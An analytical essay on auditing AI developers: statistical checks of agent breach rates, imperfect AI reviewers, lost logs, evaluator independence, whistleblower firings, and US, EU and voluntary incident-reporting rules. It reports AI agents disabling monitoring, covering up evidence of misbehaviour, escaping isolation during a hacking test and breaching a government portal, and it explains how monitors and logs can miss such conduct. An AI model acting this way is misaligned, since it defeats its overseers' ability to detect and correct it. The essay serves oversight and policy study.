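Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 100,000 of its internal agent runs involved a serious breach, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. An auditor who picks about 300,000 runs at random, judges every one perfectly and finds no breach can be 95% confident that the claim is true. This figure comes from the same sampling formula as for company records.

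A developer could easily fail this test even if its claim is true. If the real rate is 1 in 200,000, the sample will contain 1.5 breaches on average and has only a 22% chance of containing none. The auditor could plan a test that allows for one breach, but it would need about 474,000 runs.

She should also look at how the developer counts runs. If it splits each long run into ten short ones, the rate of breaches per run may fall by 90% even though the agents behave the same way. An accurate overall rate can also hide a much higher rate in one dangerous activity. If a company has 10 million runs and 50 serious breaches, its overall rate is 1 in 200,000. But if all 50 happened in 100,000 tests of hacking skill, the rate in those tests is 1 in 2,000.

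### What happens when the judging is imperfect

Reading 300,000 runs at ten minutes each would take about 25 people a year, so auditors will have to leave most of the reading to AI. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, and Mother Jones reports that they relied heavily on AI agents for their analysis. They warned that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

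If the reviewer recognises only a share r of the breaches it reads, the auditor needs 1/r times as many runs.

| Share of breaches the reviewer recognises | Clean runs needed to support the claim | What 300,000 clean runs would support |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300,000 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 80% | 375,000 | Fewer than 1 in 80,000 |
| 30% | 1 million | Fewer than 1 in 30,000 |
| 5% | 6 million | Fewer than 1 in 5,000 |

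The auditor can estimate r with a back-check. She might hide 100 transcripts of known breaches among the runs and count how many the AI reviewer flags. If it flags 80, r is about 80% for breaches like those, but r could be close to zero for a type of breach that nobody has thought to plant.

False alarms are a smaller problem but could still overwhelm the auditor. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, people will have to check about 300, which is manageable. If the auditor makes the reviewer more sensitive so that it misses fewer breaches, and it then wrongly flags 1 in 20 harmless runs, people will have to check about 15,000.

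### Missing logs

All of this assumes that the developer has a log of every run. Suppose it did 10 million runs but lost the logs of 200,000 (2%). If a disk failure destroyed those logs at random, the remaining ones are still representative and the loss barely matters.

The missing logs matter a great deal if breaches made logs more likely to disappear. If 1 in 1,000 of the missing runs involved a serious breach, they included 200 breaches. The true rate would then be at least 2 in 100,000, twice what the developer claimed, even if the auditor read every surviving log and found nothing. In the worst case, where every missing run involved a serious breach, 100 missing logs out of 10 million would be enough to make the claim false.

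OpenAI reported in October that its agents had been able to disable monitoring, so this worry is not just theoretical. The same month, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as any security-critical system, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

As with the clinic's missing files, the auditor can find the gaps by starting from a list that the agents can't edit, such as the bills for computing time. She could count every unexplained gap as a possible breach. This would be harsh on a developer whose disk failed, but it would give all developers a reason to keep better records.

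### Is the incident list complete?

Reading a random sample of runs is a slow way for an auditor to check a developer's list of incidents. If serious breaches occur in 1 in 100,000 runs, the auditor would have to read 3 million runs to find about 30 breaches to compare with the list.

She could search the most likely places first, such as runs in which the AI contacted an unfamiliar website or used a password nobody had given it. Suppose these make up 1% of all runs but contain 90% of the breaches. She would find about 30 breaches in 33,000 of these runs. If 24 of them were on the developer's list, the list would contain roughly 80% of the breaches of that type.

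This would still miss the other 10% of breaches, which happened in runs that looked ordinary. The developer's staff may have searched the same likely places, so their list probably contains fewer of these breaches. A smaller random sample of ordinary runs would give the auditor some chance of finding one, and an employee who remembered an odd episode might lead her to one quickly.

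## The independence of AI auditors and the duty to report

Employees who remember an odd episode can help an auditor only if they can safely talk to her, and the public benefits only if she is free to publish what she learns. Her independence also depends on who chose her and who pays her. In late 2026, AI developers largely controlled these conditions.

### The developer chooses the auditor

OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its first embedded assessments, and Anthropic chose Faculty and METR. Experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence, according to Reuters.

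The developers haven't obviously picked lenient evaluators. METR has found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring, and thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. But a developer that dislikes such findings can choose a different evaluator next time, and evaluators know this when they write their reports.

Goodfire's position is more awkward because an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to please that company. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Its refusal is some evidence against this worry.

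### Payment in money and in access

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The credits paid for a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. They made a larger investigation possible but left METR dependent on OpenAI for its tools. A closely related model might also overlook the same kinds of misconduct.

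Illinois law, which will require audits from 2028, lets the developer pay the auditor but forbids it to make the payment depend on the results. This rule is useful but does not remove the auditor's interest in being rehired. Suppose an auditor earns $3 million a year from one developer and normally has a 90% chance of renewal each year. On average, the auditor will receive nine more years of fees, or $27 million. If one harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, expected future fees fall to $15 million, a loss of $12 million even though the developer paid this year's fee in full.

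Evaluators also need access, which the developer can withdraw. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost". Even a nonprofit that charges nothing depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Who controls publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought strict editorial control and were still seeking it on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

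Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has already worked with control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. While new evaluators are learning how its models work, it reserves the right to comment on their reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

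Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since a right to approve reports is a form of editorial control. Such control is particularly worrying when the evaluator is new, because readers have no earlier reports to judge whether it stands up to developers. OpenAI's reply does not specify who decides what is confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that could prevent an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

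METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack is an example of this in practice. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. It then redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they praised the access they eventually got.

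They also admitted that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Evaluators will feel this pressure as long as developers can refuse to let them in, even if a contract promises editorial independence.

### Apollo's terms

Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

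The terms are stricter for what employees say. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with them unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored an alert in August. If Apollo finds the alert and the manager's reply in the records, it can publish the finding. If the manager replied only in conversation, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm a failure that OpenAI may prefer to hide. If OpenAI refused, readers would learn that it hadn't attested to something, but they couldn't tell whether it was a serious failure or an engineer's mistake.

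This rule has a reasonable purpose, because employees can be wrong and an assessor shouldn't publish rumours as findings. But Apollo could instead label a statement as unconfirmed and print OpenAI's answer next to it. Transluce faces a simpler restriction. According to thezvi, it will not be able to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models.

### How good is the trade-secret argument?

The companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This is a serious concern because an idea that took a developer months of expensive experiments to find might fit into one sentence. A developer that trusts evaluators to keep its secrets will probably also show them more.

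The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A new training method might make a model cheaper to run but make its reasoning unreadable to the people monitoring it. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

The need for secrecy is a better reason to restrict evidence than to restrict conclusions. An evaluator can report that monitors missed 30% of planted breaches without explaining how the monitors work. Outsiders would still be unable to tell whether the redacted passages were genuine secrets, but a neutral reader could check some of them. If four of a report's 20 redactions were improper, a reader who examined five at random would have a 72% chance of finding at least one of them.

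The two sides have also discussed having company employees watch embedded evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Observers would protect secrets but might discourage employees from speaking frankly. A ban on working at two developers at once would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, since METR could send different people to each, but extending it to whole organisations would shrink an already small field.

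### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The original Wall Street Journal report cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation. thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

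Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

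Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. He called the explanation for the firings "pretextual", NPR reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). Wang wrote that the firings signalled to the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

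OpenAI gave a different account in a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express quotes at length. The company said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for that. It also said it agreed with the researchers about keeping models monitorable and was still committed to outside assessors.

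Korbak and Balesni said OpenAI had complained about their contact with outsiders, and the Journal's sources also described such contact. The dispute is about whether the researchers broke a clear rule and whether that was the real reason for firing them. OpenAI did not describe the alleged breach in its statement, and the researchers' denials can't prove there wasn't one, so nobody outside the dispute has enough information to say who is right.

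The firings could make assessments harder even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who has seen a colleague lose his job after working with METR, and who doesn't know what he did wrong, has good reason to tell Apollo as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three researchers by publishing a rule that lists what employees may tell an assessor.

### What California protects

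California's law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), forbids developers to silence "covered employees" or retaliate against them for speaking up. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

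The Act protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a warning to METR would have to rely on some other law for protection. The Act leaves California's general whistleblower law in place.

The protection is strong where it applies. An employee who sues has to show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

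Adding approved outside assessors to the list of recipients would close much of the gap. The amendment would have to exclude trade secrets unrelated to safety, but disclosure to an assessor bound by confidentiality is hardly riskier than disclosure to a federal agency.

### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

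Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Act lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
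4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet this threshold. The law's text makes that position understandable, since nobody died and nobody has claimed a billion dollars in damage. The closest category is deception, because OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during a test of hacking skill that wasn't designed to make them deceive anyone. But the state would also have had to find that their deception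 showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI also wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This wording would help more than the extension, because the current reporting duty already applies whether or not a model is on sale. The main obstacle is the duty's high threshold for harm.

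### Deadlines, and who hears about the incident

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised information about them every year.

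The Act does not require a developer to tell the victim of an attack, even when there is one obvious victim, as there was in July. OpenAI had documented its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August. Services Australia could still have heard nothing until September, because the state may pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies but doesn't have to warn anyone.

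Incident reports may also contain too little detail. They have to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

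### California's rules for auditors

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, but it doesn't require an outside audit. In September 2026, California's governor signed two further laws, both about AI auditors.

SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organisations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says these organisations will need appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. The Government Operations Agency must begin certifying them by 1 January 2028 and will convene working groups on safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, and CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the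 foundation for third-party audits* reports that AB 1405 bars anyone from offering or conducting an AI audit without registering.

Together, these laws could keep unqualified firms and firms with conflicts of interest out of the market. But the laws don't require developers to hire an auditor, so a company with something to hide can choose not to be audited.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the Act was signed in December 2025, the governor's office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York amended the Act in 2026, and it now follows the same template as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier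 AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois used that template for SB 315, which its governor signed in early July 2026, and added a compulsory audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. The Act takes effect in 2027, and large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to be competent to do the work and to have experience with technical experts in AI safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must grant access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published, but may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes.

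The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows.

The Act gives state officials access to the report on request, but still with redactions, so they don't automatically see more than the public. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in an investigation. A simple right to inspect that copy would better guard against improper redactions.

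The audit must cover the section of the Act on safety frameworks and published reports, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor might look at incidents anyway, because the framework has to explain how the developer identifies and responds to them. But the Act doesn't clearly require her to search the logs and check that the developer reported every incident it should have. The lawmakers evidently considered auditing incident reporting, because they will accept a federal law as a substitute only if its audits cover it.

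Illinois uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so another attack like July's might not count there either. When an incident does count, the developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened. This is a better starting point than "discovery", because a company can't delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain.

### Europe's duties

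The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

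A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise an initial report of incidents involving a model within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The cybersecurity category fits the July attack much better than anything in SB 53. Whether the Act applied would probably depend on whether the models in OpenAI's test counted as being on the European market.

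The code also calls for outside evaluators to test models for systemic risks. A developer can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is realistic, but a developer might easily qualify for it by setting a fee too low or a deadline too short to attract qualified evaluators.

### The White House Accord

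On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that monitoring, work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

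Sending an auditor's findings to the board would help in cases like OpenAI's, where early warnings never reached the leaders who could have understood them. But the accord doesn't name an official auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

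Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no penalty. Its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessments as a way to keep its commitments under the accord.

The table compares the rules that apply to developers. It leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405 because they regulate auditors.

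| Rule | Who reports incidents | Who audits | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, within 15 days | No audit required | Officials see incident reports. The public sees frameworks and a yearly anonymised summary | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer, within 72 hours | No audit required | Officials see incident reports. The public sees safety protocols | $1 million, then $3 million |
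| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | The developer, within 72 hours | A third party that the developer chooses and pays | The public and officials see a redacted audit report. Officials see incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions | Mainly the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
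| White House Accord | No duty to report outside the company | An auditor or evaluator that works with the developer | A committee of the company's board | None |

### Would a developer report?

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. As with polluters that report themselves to the EPA, whether a company reports its failures depends on how the fine compares with what it would lose by confessing.

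Let P be the fine for hiding an incident, K the cost to the developer if the incident becomes public, and d the probability that it comes out anyway. Silence costs d(P + K) on average. If reporting makes the incident public, it costs K, so a purely self-interested developer reports only if:

d > K / (P + K)

If publicity would cost $20 million in lost business and P is $1 million, d must exceed 95%. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum European fine is $300 million, so d only has to exceed about 6%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the true difference is probably smaller.

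Confidential reporting can have an equally large effect. Suppose a confidential report costs the developer only $2 million, while exposure would still cost $20 million plus the $1 million fine. The developer then gains by reporting if d exceeds 2/21, or about 10%. California therefore has a good reason to keep reports secret, much as confidentiality persuades pilots to report their mistakes. The drawback is that customers and victims may never find out. A duty to warn the victim privately would make reporting somewhat more expensive for the developer, but it would preserve most of the benefit of confidentiality.

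### What Gujarat had that these rules lack

In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% when plants were randomly assigned auditors, a central fund paid those auditors a flat fee, and independent engineers rechecked some of their readings without warning. The auditors later earned more if their readings were accurate.

None of these features appears in the AI arrangements. Developers choose their own auditors in Illinois, under the White House Accord and in the embedded assessments. No central fund pays the auditors, no second team routinely repeats a sample of their work, and nobody pays them more for accurate reports.

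The Illinois law looks more like the system that failed in Gujarat. There, too, auditors needed qualifications and the plants paid them. Gujarat even barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, a limit missing from the audit rules in SB 315. But Illinois bans payment by results, and it requires publication, which lets outside experts criticise a weak audit.

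A state could copy much of the Gujarat reform. Each large developer would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the state would pick an auditor at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. A second team would recheck a fifth of the auditor's findings. If the auditor had softened five findings, the second team would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of them.

Rechecking could be easier than it was in Gujarat, because a saved transcript stays the same, unlike a chimney's emissions, which change from day to day. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, along with its logs. Judgements would be harder to recheck, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a model was deceiving its user. Paying auditors to agree with the second team might therefore reward conventional opinions over correct ones.

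### The case against compulsory audits

The simplest objection is that there aren't enough qualified auditors. If ten developers each needed a team like Apollo's, with six people for four months, the work would take only 20 person-years. But few people can do it, and developers can usually pay them more. *Trust but Verify* gives some idea of how small the field is. One contributor works at Transluce, and others have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives incident reports.

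A legal requirement would give people a reason to train as auditors and firms a reason to hire them. Illinois has allowed about 18 months between signing its law and the first audits. That might be enough time to train people to check documents and controls, but probably not to produce many experts in detecting deception by models. Randomly assigning auditors to developers would work badly if there were very few auditors, since most might have a conflict of interest with any given developer.

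Critics can also argue that the standards are immature. The Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on several of these laws, says that the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risks is a voluntary one that a US standards agency published in 2023. If a law specified a detailed test today, developers might still be running it years after it stopped measuring anything useful.

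The immaturity of AI safety science is a good reason to avoid writing particular tests into law, but auditors can still check simple facts, such as whether a developer did the assessments it promised, whether managers saw the results, and whether the incident list omits anything in the logs. Accountants and security specialists could do part of this work, leaving evaluators, who are scarce, to test the models.

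The objection that audits become a box-ticking exercise is harder to answer. Illinois audits will mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a company can make its audit easier by promising less. A clean report could then reassure customers and legislators who don't know how little it covered. Gujarat's compulsory audits continued for more than a decade while auditors reported only about a third of the violations that engineers could find.

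But voluntary audits have the same weakness, and a developer can also cancel them. METR and Redwood say they softened nothing essential in their report, though they still had to consider whether other developers would refuse them access. Compulsory audits would remove that worry. They would be much more useful if the state also chose the auditor, because otherwise a developer could respond to a harsh report by hiring a more lenient firm the next year.
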